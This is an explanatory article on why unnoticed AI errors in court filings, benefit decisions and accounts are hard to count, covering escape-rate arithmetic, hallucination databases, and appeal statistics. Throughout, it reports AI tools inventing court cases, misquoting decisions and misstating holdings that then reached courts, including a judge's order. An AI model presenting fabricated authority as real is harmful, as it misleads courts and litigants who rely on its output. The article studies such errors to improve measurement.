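# Unnoticed AI errors in legal, administrative and financial work, and why they are hard to count

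## What an unnoticed error is, and the rates that describe it

Lawyers, officials and accountants use generative AI, software that produces text and figures on request, to draft court filings, benefit decisions, letters, ledgers and financial reports. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using these tools rose from 14% to 26% in a year, and another in which more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who responded reported using at least one AI tool. These drafts contain mistakes, and people check them before release. The New York court rules that Williams analyses rely almost entirely on that check. An unnoticed error is a mistake that the person checking misses.

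Such errors are hard to count because an error enters the record only when somebody notices it. Williams argues that sensible use of a tool requires evidence on how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure before it does harm. For legal AI, researchers have so far measured only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at single points in time. They have not measured how likely someone is to catch a failure, which determines how many errors stay hidden.

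### Unnoticed by whom

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) is a paper on the time AI saves, written by an independent researcher who also builds AI software. It gives a usable definition of an error: "whatever the task's owner would send back". This includes wrong figures and fabricated citations, which are references to court decisions or other sources that do not exist. A caught error is one found during a check. An escaped error is missed in review and is still in the work when someone files, sends, pays or publishes it.

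Anyone who quotes a number of unnoticed errors has to say at which stage they went unnoticed, because most documents pass through several people and an error that one overlooks may be obvious to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that a set of AI drafts contains 1,000 errors. The person who prompted the AI notices 500 when reading the drafts, and a reviewing colleague notices 250 more. The remaining 250 leave the office as escaped errors. Recipients then notice 25 of these, opposing lawyers or auditors notice another 45, and 180 stay in the files permanently. So 500 errors went unnoticed by the drafter, 250 by the office and 180 by everyone. Outsiders learn of 70 at most, since an office rarely publishes the errors its own reviewers caught.

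### Three rates

The drafting error rate, q, is the share of AI drafts that are wrong before anyone reviews them. The catch rate, s, is the share of the errors present that a given check finds. If each draft contains at most one error that matters, and reviewers repair what they catch, then the escape rate, the share of released work that still contains such an error, is q(1 − s). Lijo uses the same expression.

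In three invented examples, the organization whose AI makes the most errors has the lowest escape rate. A law firm's AI drafts 1,000 briefs, and 100 contain a fabricated citation (q = 10%). A clerk looks up every citation and notices 95 of the bad briefs (s = 95%), so 5 go to court, an escape rate of 0.5%. A benefits office's AI drafts 1,000 decisions, and 20 rest on the wrong income (q = 2%). Caseworkers compare few of them with the payslips and notice 5 of the errors (s = 25%), so 15 wrong decisions reach claimants, an escape rate of 1.5%. A company's AI books 10 of 1,000 invoices to the wrong expense account (q = 1%). The monthly check that debits equal credits cannot detect this, because the totals still balance. The bookkeeper happens to spot one (s = 10%), so 9 wrong entries remain, an escape rate of 0.9%.

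An error can be noticed and still not be corrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the main US food-assistance programme and assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that human reviewers correct 80% of those flagged. On these assumptions, 64% of detectable errors are corrected, 16% are flagged but not corrected, and 20% are never flagged. The simulated AI cannot detect some other types of error, so its catch rate for those is zero.

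Every rate also needs a denominator, the total number of documents, decisions or entries in which one counts errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents. GPT-5.1, the newest, got 6.57% of its case citations wrong, either inventing the case or attaching the wrong name to a real reference. If these errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one, though they probably cluster, which would lower that figure. The same model therefore has a drafting error rate of about 7% per citation and up to about 74% per 20-citation brief.

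Where people review only part of the work, the choice of denominator matters again. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers, gives the error rate among answers released without review as

q(1 − R)/(1 − b),

where b is the share of answers that reviewers look at and R is the share of all errors that falls within that part. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are wrong, and reviewers look at 2,000 answers that include 300 of the errors and fix them all. The 200 remaining errors make up 2% of everything released but 2.5% of what nobody reviewed.

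The formula in *Auditing the Judge* also implies that two offices with equally good reviewers can release very different shares of wrong work because one started with worse drafts.

### What a count of caught errors leaves open

Suppose an organisation produces 10,000 AI-assisted documents and its reviewers find 40 errors. If q is 0.5%, the drafts contained 50 errors, and reviewers caught 80% of them and missed 10. If q is 20%, the drafts contained 2,000 errors, and reviewers caught 2% of them and missed 1,960. The expected number of caught errors in N documents is N × q × s, so the count fixes q × s at 0.4% but does not determine q or s separately.

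| Catch rate s | Drafting error rate q | Errors in the drafts | Caught | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 1.6% |
| 2% | 20% | 2,000 | 40 | 1,960 | 19.6% |

If reviewers caught 40 errors and s is the share of errors they caught, the number that escaped is 40 × (1 − s)/s. This ranges from zero, if they caught every error, to 9,960, if every document was wrong. A small mistake in estimating s changes the result most when s is low. Raising the assumed catch rate from 2% to 4% lowers the estimate by 1,000 escaped errors, whereas raising it from 80% to 82% lowers it by about one.

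More data of the same kind does not help, because 4,000 caught errors among a million documents still don't show whether errors are common and rarely caught or less common and often caught. Statisticians face the same problem with other under-reported events. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) assumes that the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, with mean λ. If victims report each event with probability p, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp, so every pair of λ and p with the same product fits the reports equally well. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves a similar result for residents' reports to a city. The remedy is outside information, such as a set of cases in which reporting is known to be complete, as *A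 Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) suggests. For AI errors, a random audit, meaning a full re-check of a random sample of finished work, can provide that information.

Trends are just as ambiguous. If the count rises from 40 to 80, the drafts may contain twice as many errors, or reviewers may be catching twice the share of them. A public tally of errors in court filings adds another unknown, because it includes only errors that the filer's own review missed. The tally depends on q, on the share of errors that the filer missed, and on the share of those that the court or the opponent noticed. It can therefore fall because law firms check more carefully or because judges check less.

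### Deciding what counts as an error

Calculating these rates requires someone who can tell which documents are wrong. Liu and colleagues sort citation errors into five kinds: a case that does not exist, a case name that does not match its reference, a wrong page number, a misquotation, and a real case that does not support the claim made for it. A good database settles whether a case exists, but a poor one may miss real cases. In the researchers' test set, 132 correct citations returned no result in CourtListener, a free archive of US opinions, and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them.

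Whether a case supports a claim is often arguable, and arguing for a generous reading is part of a lawyer's job. Williams notes that what counts as correct in legal work depends on jurisdiction, doctrine and strategy. Where competent experts disagree, q has no single value.

The standard for what counts as an error can greatly change the measured error rate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 clinical notes that three AI products had written from 142 consultations. An AI reviewer judged the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions, with the model and the evidence unchanged. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any suspicion it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient one. Across all the standards tried, the share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%. The study covers medicine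 rather than law, but there is little reason to expect legal argument to be more clear-cut than a record of what a patient said.

Omissions, such as a missing controlling case or material fact, are harder to find than errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a wrong sum, because nothing on the page points to them. Williams's conclusion that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work is a little too strong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), researchers improved the detection of omissions from clinical notes by first listing the facts in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note. The same method could work for a benefits file, which has a limited number of pages. It helps much less with a missing precedent, because the list would have to cover the relevant law.

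AI reviewers can be much worse at catching omissions than additions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested them on answer keys for word-meaning tasks, some with two wrong entries added and some with two right entries removed. A mid-sized model caught 86% of the additions and 14.8% of the removals. The largest model recovered 37.5% of the removals, but it proposed adding more than five unsupported entries for every key that was already correct. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI reviews of psychology papers, where the seven planted errors that no system caught were all omissions.

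Such gaps produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because caught errors differ systematically from missed ones. If a set of drafts contained 100 errors of commission and 100 omissions, and reviewers detected each type at the same rate as that mid-sized model, they would catch 86 errors of commission and about 15 omissions. Errors of commission would then make up 85% of the recorded errors, although they were only half of the errors in the drafts.

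### Deciding whether AI made it

People made these mistakes before AI did. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 US court order that discusses a made-up citation, and their checking software found more than ten typing errors in briefs that predate large language models. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports 263 confirmed mistakes in 60 randomly chosen published papers on AI, all of which the papers' own authors had missed.

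Judges have drawn different conclusions about whether AI was responsible for fake citations. In the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde -v- The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a claim against a London council, the claimant's pleadings cited five fictitious cases. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that Mr Justice Ritchie was unable to find that AI was to blame. Canadian Lawyer reported that a judge of Canada's Federal Court, faced with non-existent cases in a litigant's submissions, found that reliance on generative AI was the only logical explanation. A count of confirmed AI errors would include the Canadian case but not the English one, even though the evidence was much the same.

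The denominator is just as uncertain. Canada's Federal Court requires litigants to declare AI-generated content, but its chief justice said that only "three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 did so, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. He also told Law360 Canada that more than half the room raises a hand when someone at a conference asks who uses AI. A conference audience is not a sample of filings, but the two observations are hard to reconcile unless many litigants use AI without declaring it. Suppose the court had found fabricated citations in 28 of those filings. The error rate would be 0.1% of all filings, or 1% of filings involving AI if a tenth of them did. Dividing by the four declared filings would give 700%, which is impossible for a share of filings.

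Software that detects AI-like prose can supply a rough denominator. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined US federal complaints filed by people without a lawyer, using a detector calibrated on complaints from before generative AI. Among later complaints not written on a standard form, it put the net share with AI-like prose at 13.9%. This figure describes the group and can't show whether AI wrote a particular complaint. The detector would also miss AI text that a person had rewritten well.

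Lijo proposes auditing the finished work of people with and without AI and subtracting the unaided escape rate from the assisted one. This measures the effect of AI use without requiring anyone to determine which errors the AI made. If 5% of the assisted work and 3% of the unaided work contains an escaped error, AI use added two percentage points to the escape rate, provided that people were randomly assigned to work with or without it.

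### Hard cases

An AI preparing a benefits decision might enter a monthly income of $1,210 instead of $1,120 without changing the award. An auditor of payments would record no error, but a supervisor who cares about the accuracy of the file would send it back. It seems better to count the wrong figure as an error and grade its consequences separately, because it could matter if the rules change later. Reviewers may also notice such a slip and leave it, so a low correction rate on trivial figures does not prove a low catch rate.

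In *Ayinde*, one of the submissions made a sound legal argument but cited a case that did not exist. Ritchie J called the submission "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", as Local Government Lawyer's *Judge blasts claimant lawyers for “appalling professional behaviour” in JR proceedings* reported. A reviewer would have to look up the case to find the error, because checking the legal argument alone would not reveal it. The false citation counts as an error even though the argument was sound, because a citation is a factual claim that the court needs to be able to rely on.

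The last case is a human error that the AI copied. A tenant tells the AI, wrongly, that the deadline for an appeal is 60 days, and the AI writes a letter that relies on it. Researchers have documented that language models tend to accept false premises, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes this outcome as probably the most likely one, and the most concerning, when people without lawyers ask for legal help. The letter is wrong, so it belongs in q. Its catch rate is likely to be very low if the tenant is the only reviewer, since the tenant already believes the mistake. Whether AI use caused the error depends on who would have written the letter otherwise. The tenant writing alone would have made the same mistake, but a lawyer would probably have corrected the deadline.

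## What the count of fabricated court citations leaves out

The usual figure for AI errors in court comes from the AI Hallucination Cases database, which contains only cases where somebody noticed a problem. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations (material that a language model makes up). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

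### What gets into the database

Charlotin counts court decisions, not filings. A decision qualifies if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, which he describes as a judgment call. He states on his page that the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations or of AI use in court filings.

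The list grew from 160 cases in July 2025, according to a French headline, to 1,522 at the end of May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Charlotin's page. The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October total. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, sorted the US entries by who had filed the material. People representing themselves had filed it in 885 entries (59%) and lawyers in 587 (39%). Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, because the database also includes warnings and orders to explain.

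Self-represented people also make up most of the British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of its 100 entries to them and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that his figures do not establish which group makes more errors.

For *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched public decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a cited case. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions. Self-represented litigants had filed the material in 87 of those decisions. In 82, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the fake cases.

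In 54 of the 111 decisions, the court noted that a party had cited fictitious cases but did not identify them. If all 211 known fakes came from the other 57 decisions, the average was 3.7 per decision, and applying that average to the 54 would add about 200 more. Even that larger total would include only fakes that a judge had noticed. Macintosh Zheng calls his figure a floor. He is also building a citation checker called CaseCheck, which gives him a reason to present the problem as large, but he publishes his list of decisions, so others can check it. Charlotin has also built a checker, but he told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

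### How a false citation reaches the count

A false citation has to pass six filters after filing before it appears in a count like these. Somebody has to look up the case, recognise that something is wrong and raise it with the court. A judge has to write about it, the court has to publish the decision, and a compiler has to find it. If each filter lets through a share *p* of the errors that reach it, the share of filed errors that someone eventually counts is

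p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If each of the six filters let through 70% of the errors that reached it, the count would include about 12% of all errors. If each let through 50%, the count would include less than 2%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, but six filters that each remove a moderate share of errors would together remove most of them.

Opposing lawyers do not always check the citations in a brief. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal about a fall on a loose brick, the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the injured woman's brief while preparing for the hearing. Ten other citations misrepresented the law. Neither the landowner's lawyer nor the City's had mentioned any of this. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts the City's lawyer's explanation that she had read the brief but concentrated on the part that concerned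 her client.

Someone who does check a citation may still miss the error. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court found that roughly half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or were falsely labelled as that court's decisions. A search by name would find the mislabelled cases, and a hurried reader might stop there. The government's brief had not addressed the fabrications, and the judges asked its lawyer whether the government should have noticed them.

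People who recognise a fake citation are not obliged to tell the judge at once. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, repeats a second-hand story about a lawyer who found fake citations in the opposing lawyer's brief and wrote to him privately. He threatened her with sanctions, then filed a corrected brief about a week later without acknowledging the mistake. The judge had nothing to rule on, so a database of decisions would miss the episode.

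A judge may also question a lawyer about false citations without putting anything in writing. Pfefferkorn left one such matter out of *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* because no written opinion had appeared, even though the court had questioned the lawyer at a hearing about hallucinations in his brief and the news media had covered it. Or a judge can ignore a citation whose source can't be found and decide the case on other grounds, or mention it too briefly to meet Charlotin's rule.

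Publication matters most where the decision is the only public record of the fabricated citations. In a Canadian immigration case, *Sinkova*, a self-represented litigant cited six fabricated cases. The Federal Court struck her written argument from its record, so anyone looking for those citations afterwards would depend on the published decision. Lower courts publish far fewer of their decisions. This may be why only 5 of Lee's 100 British entries come from the County Court, compared with 17 from the High Court, although the County Court handles many more claims.

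People who compile these cases depend on search terms and tips. Robert reports that Charlotin uses referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to obtain there. Many entries credit an outside source. The entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeals court decision of 28 May 2026, credits Volokh, the name of a law professor and his widely read legal blog. A similar ruling from a small court that no blogger follows would be easier to miss.

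### False citations in judgments

Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI in *Contreras*, but marks the use as implied rather than established. He records one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule. An appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back. The entry suggests that hallucinated material got into the trial court's own decision. Without an appeal, that decision would have stood, and the database would probably not include it.

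A federal court in Mississippi issued a temporary order in a dispute over teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a non-existent appeals decision, quoted passages that were not in the legislation, misidentified the parties and attributed declarations to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the trial court called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, cancelled the injunction that followed and moved the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has also acknowledged using ChatGPT for an order citing two non-existent cases.

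Few entries involve judges. In Vaquill's count, only about 20 of the 1,492 US entries name neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant, and those include experts, prosecutors and others as well as judges. Judges may make fewer of these errors, but their errors may also go unnoticed more often. The winning side has little reason to look for faults in a judgment, and the losing side may look only if it can afford an appeal. An undetected false citation in a judgment can also do more harm than one in a brief, because a later lawyer can cite the judgment, which is real, as authority for the false rule.

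### Why non-existent cases dominate the tally

Liu and colleagues illustrate their five types of citation error with court cases. Some types take a checker a minute to find, and others take an hour.

| Error | Court example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case | Search for the case |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer's reference for a case called *Tinch* led to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Open the reference and compare the names |
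| Wrong page number | One court warned a lawyer who had given no page numbers that it would disregard such citations | Turn to the page and look for the passage |
| Misquotation | A litigant quoted words from *Chambers v. NASCO* that are not in the decision | Search the full text of the decision |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on a point about defamation that the opinion does not discuss | Read the opinion and decide what it supports |

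Fabricated citations are the easiest type of error to verify and the most common in the record. The legal-forms company LawDistrict examined 3,609 documented errors in US cases and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026).

Fabricated cases are easier to identify than misused ones, partly because a clerk can search for twenty case names in the time it takes to read one long opinion. A lawyer can also defend a strained reading of a real case as advocacy, but cannot defend citing one that does not exist. A judge can therefore state in one sentence that a case is fictitious, whereas a finding of misrepresentation may need a page of reasoning. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a misused real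 case passes the usual database check of whether a precedent exists and is still good law. Automated checkers also find non-existent cases more reliably than misused ones.

The mix of errors in the count could therefore differ sharply from the mix in the filings. Suppose a set of filings contains 100 fabricated cases and 400 misrepresented ones. If 20% of the fabrications and 2.5% of the misrepresentations are recorded, the count will include 20 fabrications and 10 misrepresentations. LawDistrict found the same two-to-one ratio, but the filings in this example contain four times as many misrepresentations as fabrications.

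The mix of errors may also be changing. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If AI tools invent fewer cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the count of fabricated citations will fall by more than the number of errors.

### Who errs and who gets caught

Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases from Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers were filing this material. The cases ran from June 2023 to early October 2025, and in each one an attorney's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. They involved 129 firms and government offices, about 90% of which were solo practices (50.4%) or firms of 2 to 25 lawyers (39.5%). The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

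She concludes that the typical case of misplaced reliance on AI involves a solo or small firm using ChatGPT on behalf of a plaintiff. That describes the recorded cases accurately, but it is a weaker guide to who makes the errors, partly because most law firms are small. Even if every firm were equally likely to appear, small firms would make up most of the list. A fair comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings by firms of each size, which nobody has.

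Suppose that small firms file 60% of AI-assisted briefs and larger firms file 40%. For small firms to make up 90% of the recorded cases, each of their briefs must be six times as likely to be recorded as a larger firm's. Small firms might file six times as many fabricated citations per brief and face the same scrutiny as larger firms. Or both might make errors at the same rate, while courts and opponents record 30% of small firms' errors and only 5% of larger firms'. Small firms would also make up 90% of the cases if they had twice the error rate and each error were three times as likely to be exposed.

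Solo lawyers probably make more of these errors than lawyers at large firms, since they may have no colleague to check citations and no subscription to a commercial database, and Pfefferkorn describes the pressure of their caseloads. Their errors may also be more likely to be exposed, because a large firm may have the staff to find a mistake after filing and correct it before anyone complains. Large firms also make these errors, and her sample includes two with more than 1,000 lawyers. The 90% figure probably reflects both effects. Her data cannot separate them, but checking a random sample of filings from firms of each size would.

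The split between lawyers and self-represented litigants has the same weakness. Lee opens his review with a quotation urging "extreme caution" when self-represented litigants cite earlier cases. Judges who follow that advice will check a larger share of those litigants' citations than of lawyers' citations. They will therefore find a larger share of those litigants' errors, even if both groups make errors equally often.

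### How often AI invents cases in drafts

A more direct approach is to have AI write legal documents and then check every citation. In the Princeton experiment that supplied the previous section's figure for GPT-5.1, Liu and colleagues did this with eight ChatGPT models, the latest from late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version, so these were the models people without a lawyer were likely to use. The researchers asked for documents like those in which courts had found hallucinations.

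The researchers looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and in Westlaw, a subscription database. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. A 2024 GPT-4o model had the lowest rate, 1.23%. The later GPT-5.1 had a rate of 6.57%, and the researchers estimated the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at about 0.001.

These rates leave out misquotations and misrepresented holdings, so Liu and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. But the rates could overstate errors in ordinary legal work, because the prompts were modelled on filings that went wrong and may be harder. The researchers also found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. The real cases that GPT-3.5 cited had a median of over 500 citations elsewhere, compared with 105 for GPT-4o, the lowest of any model. GPT-4o still had the lowest error rate,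 so obscurity alone can't explain the later rise in errors.

OpenAI has since replaced all eight models, and current rates may be much lower. *Nature* reported on an analysis that gave old test prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The newest models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and its results may not carry over to court citations, because a scientific paper often exists in many copies across the web, whereas the full text of a minor court ruling may be available only by subscription. Repeating the Princeton test with current models would show whether rates have fallen in legal drafting, but no one appears to have published such a repeat yet.

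Products that search a legal database before answering also make errors. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues put their error rates at 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those rates are not comparable with the Princeton ones, because Magesh and colleagues judged whole answers to research questions, while the Princeton team judged single citations. The 2025 rates are also for older versions of the products.

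### "A few cases among millions"

Some people use the count to argue that the problem is tiny. Clio divides about 955 documented US cases by the roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023 and gets about 0.002%.

1. Courts have documented hallucinations in about 955 US cases since January 2023.
2. People filed about 40 million US court cases in that period.
3. Courts document nearly every hallucination that reaches them.
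4. Any of the 40 million cases could have contained one.
5. Therefore hallucinations affect about 0.002% of the cases in which they could occur.

The two figures at the start are reasonable rough counts, and they show how seldom a US case leads to a documented finding. But the conclusion also depends on the two assumptions that follow them, and both are probably false. *Landberg* and the privately corrected brief show how easily a false citation can escape documentation. A large share of court cases also never involve a brief that cites precedents, let alone one that AI helped to write. Many debt claims, for example, end without the defendant replying.

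Clio concedes that its count includes only the hallucinations that somebody caught and that its denominator includes filings made without AI. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose that one affected case in 20 reaches the database, so the true number is 19,100, and that 2% of the 40 million cases, or 800,000, contain an AI-assisted brief with citations. The rate is then 2.4%, a thousand times the original figure. More favorable assumptions would give a lower rate, but nothing in the tally rules these out.

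### From a rising tally to a rising error rate

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same database. A Social Science Space analysis of entries up to mid-December 2025 found "an explosion of hallucination incidents" that year. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to 12 October. Recorded incidents certainly multiplied, but concluding that AI-assisted filings had become more error-prone also requires assuming that the number of such filings and the share of errors reaching the database stayed the same.

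Neither AI use nor scrutiny of court filings is likely to have stayed constant. In the survey that Williams cites, the share of legal professionals using generative AI nearly doubled in a year. Scrutiny has probably increased as well. Clio reports that in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court penalised a party about $10,000 for fabricated citations. The court refused to award the opponent its legal fees because the opponent should have caught them. A federal judge in Texas wrote the same year that he expects all parties to alert the court to such errors. Readers also began sending cases to Charlotin once his database was well known.

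The table uses invented figures for two years, with two versions of the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same error rate | Year 2, half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of these that reach the count | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 200 | 100 |

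If AI use and effective checking both double, the count of fabricated citations rises fourfold, even though each AI-assisted filing is as likely to contain one as before. If the error rate also halves, the count still doubles. Something like this may have happened in 2024. The error rate in the Princeton drafting study fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o model, yet the US entries involving lawyers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Those entries are few, and courts often rule months after a filing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

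A rising tally still matters to the courts, because each recorded case takes up a judge's time whatever the underlying error rate. The rise can also reflect real growth in the number of false citations. In the middle column of the table, the rate per filing stays the same but twice as many affected filings reach the courts, and the unchanged rate does not help the opposing litigants.

The count has recently begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and the findings on academic references make that plausible. But some of the fall may come from delays in adding cases to the database, which grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, only 117 entries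 belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise. The third quarter would need 86 more entries to match the first, so delays may not explain the whole decline. Some of the rest could come from a shift from invented cases to misused real ones, or from judges who have seen many fake citations and no longer write about each one.

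## What appeals show about administrative decisions nobody challenged

A benefits office or an insurer usually learns that it has wrongly refused someone only when that person complains or appeals. No opposing lawyer checks the refusal for faults, and the official who signed it rarely reopens the file. On appeal, someone decides the case a second time, so the office can compare the two decisions, but only for refusals that people challenge. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the correct answer for a case. In the standard example, bail, a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them.

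### Who appeals

Much of the best evidence on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older and disabled Americans eligible for Medicare can choose instead of the public scheme. These plans require prior authorization for many treatments, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF.

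The money at stake affects who appeals. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's inspector general, describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who asked for a walker costing about $112. The insurer refused because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Many people would buy the walker themselves or do without it, but few could pay for a stay in a long-term care hospital, which cost Medicare $43,000 on average in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

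The Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) reports that many patients do not know they can appeal, and others need help to do it well. Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer, won approval for a liver transplant that her insurer had refused several times, with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. Illness can also stop people from pursuing an appeal. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that patients usually wait in hospital, often for five or six days, while they appeal over the next stage of their care, and an exhausted patient may go home instead.

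The strength of the case also affects which refusals are appealed, since a doctor who thinks the insurer had good reason to refuse has little reason to spend time on an appeal. Challenged refusals are therefore more likely to be wrong than the average refusal. Poverty, illness and ignorance of the rules can have the opposite effect, because they keep people from challenging some of the worst refusals.

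Appeals within the public Medicare scheme, which requires prior authorization for a few services, show why it is hard to judge unchallenged decisions from challenged ones. In 2022 people appealed against 19.6% of ambulance transport refusals and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed against only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment and supplies, but won 63.9%. These figures could mean that patients challenged only the most blatant equipment refusals, or that reviewers were wrong more often when they refused equipment.

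People almost never appeal a decision that wrongly gives them something. Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million prior authorization requests in full in 2024. If 1% of those approvals were wrong, there would be 487,000 errors, more than the roughly 380,000 refusals that the insurers reversed on appeal. Insurers defend prior authorization as a check on overtreatment, so wrong approvals matter to them, but they need something other than appeals to find them. Benefit agencies look for wrong approvals with quality-control samples, a form of the random audits described later.

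### Between 8% and 98%

Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims. People appeal against 100 of the refusals, and the appeal body overturns 80 of them. If its rulings are correct, 80 of the challenged refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has reviewed the other 900. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

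In general, the share of refusals that were wrong is

a × v + (1 − a) × u,

where a is the share that people appeal against, v is the share of appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong. The appeal figures supply a and v. They leave u anywhere between 0 and 1, so the range is always 1 − a wide, here 90 percentage points. As with counts of caught errors, more cases would not narrow it.

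| Assumption about the 900 unchallenged refusals | Wrong refusals in 1,000 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 80 | 8% |
| 20% were wrong | 260 | 26% |
| 80% were wrong, as among the challenged ones | 800 | 80% |
| All were wrong | 980 | 98% |

Even this wide range depends on counting every overturned refusal as an error. An appellant may win by sending a doctor's letter that the office had never seen. The refusal was then correct on the evidence the office had, although the person may have been entitled to the money all along. If 50 of the 80 successful appeals were like this, only 30 of the challenged refusals were errors when the office made them, and the range becomes 3% to 93%. Appeal bodies also sometimes uphold refusals that were wrong. Counting the 20 upheld refusals as possible errors raises the upper limit to 95%.

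When an appeal succeeds because of new evidence, the original decision may still have been at fault. If the office should have asked for the doctor's letter and an AI-drafted decision included no suggestion to do so, the draft contained an omission. An auditor therefore has to judge both what was in the file and what the office should have asked for.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

People do not appeal refusals at random, and the reasons they give for appealing often include a belief that the office got it wrong. We therefore can't assume that the 80% error rate among challenged refusals in the example also applies to unchallenged ones.

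A safer assumption is that unchallenged refusals are wrong *no more often* than challenged ones. This lowers the upper limit from 98% to 80% and leaves the lower limit at 8%. The assumption seems plausible wherever people can judge their own chances of winning. It fails if those with the strongest claims are the least able to appeal, or if the office's letter never reaches them.

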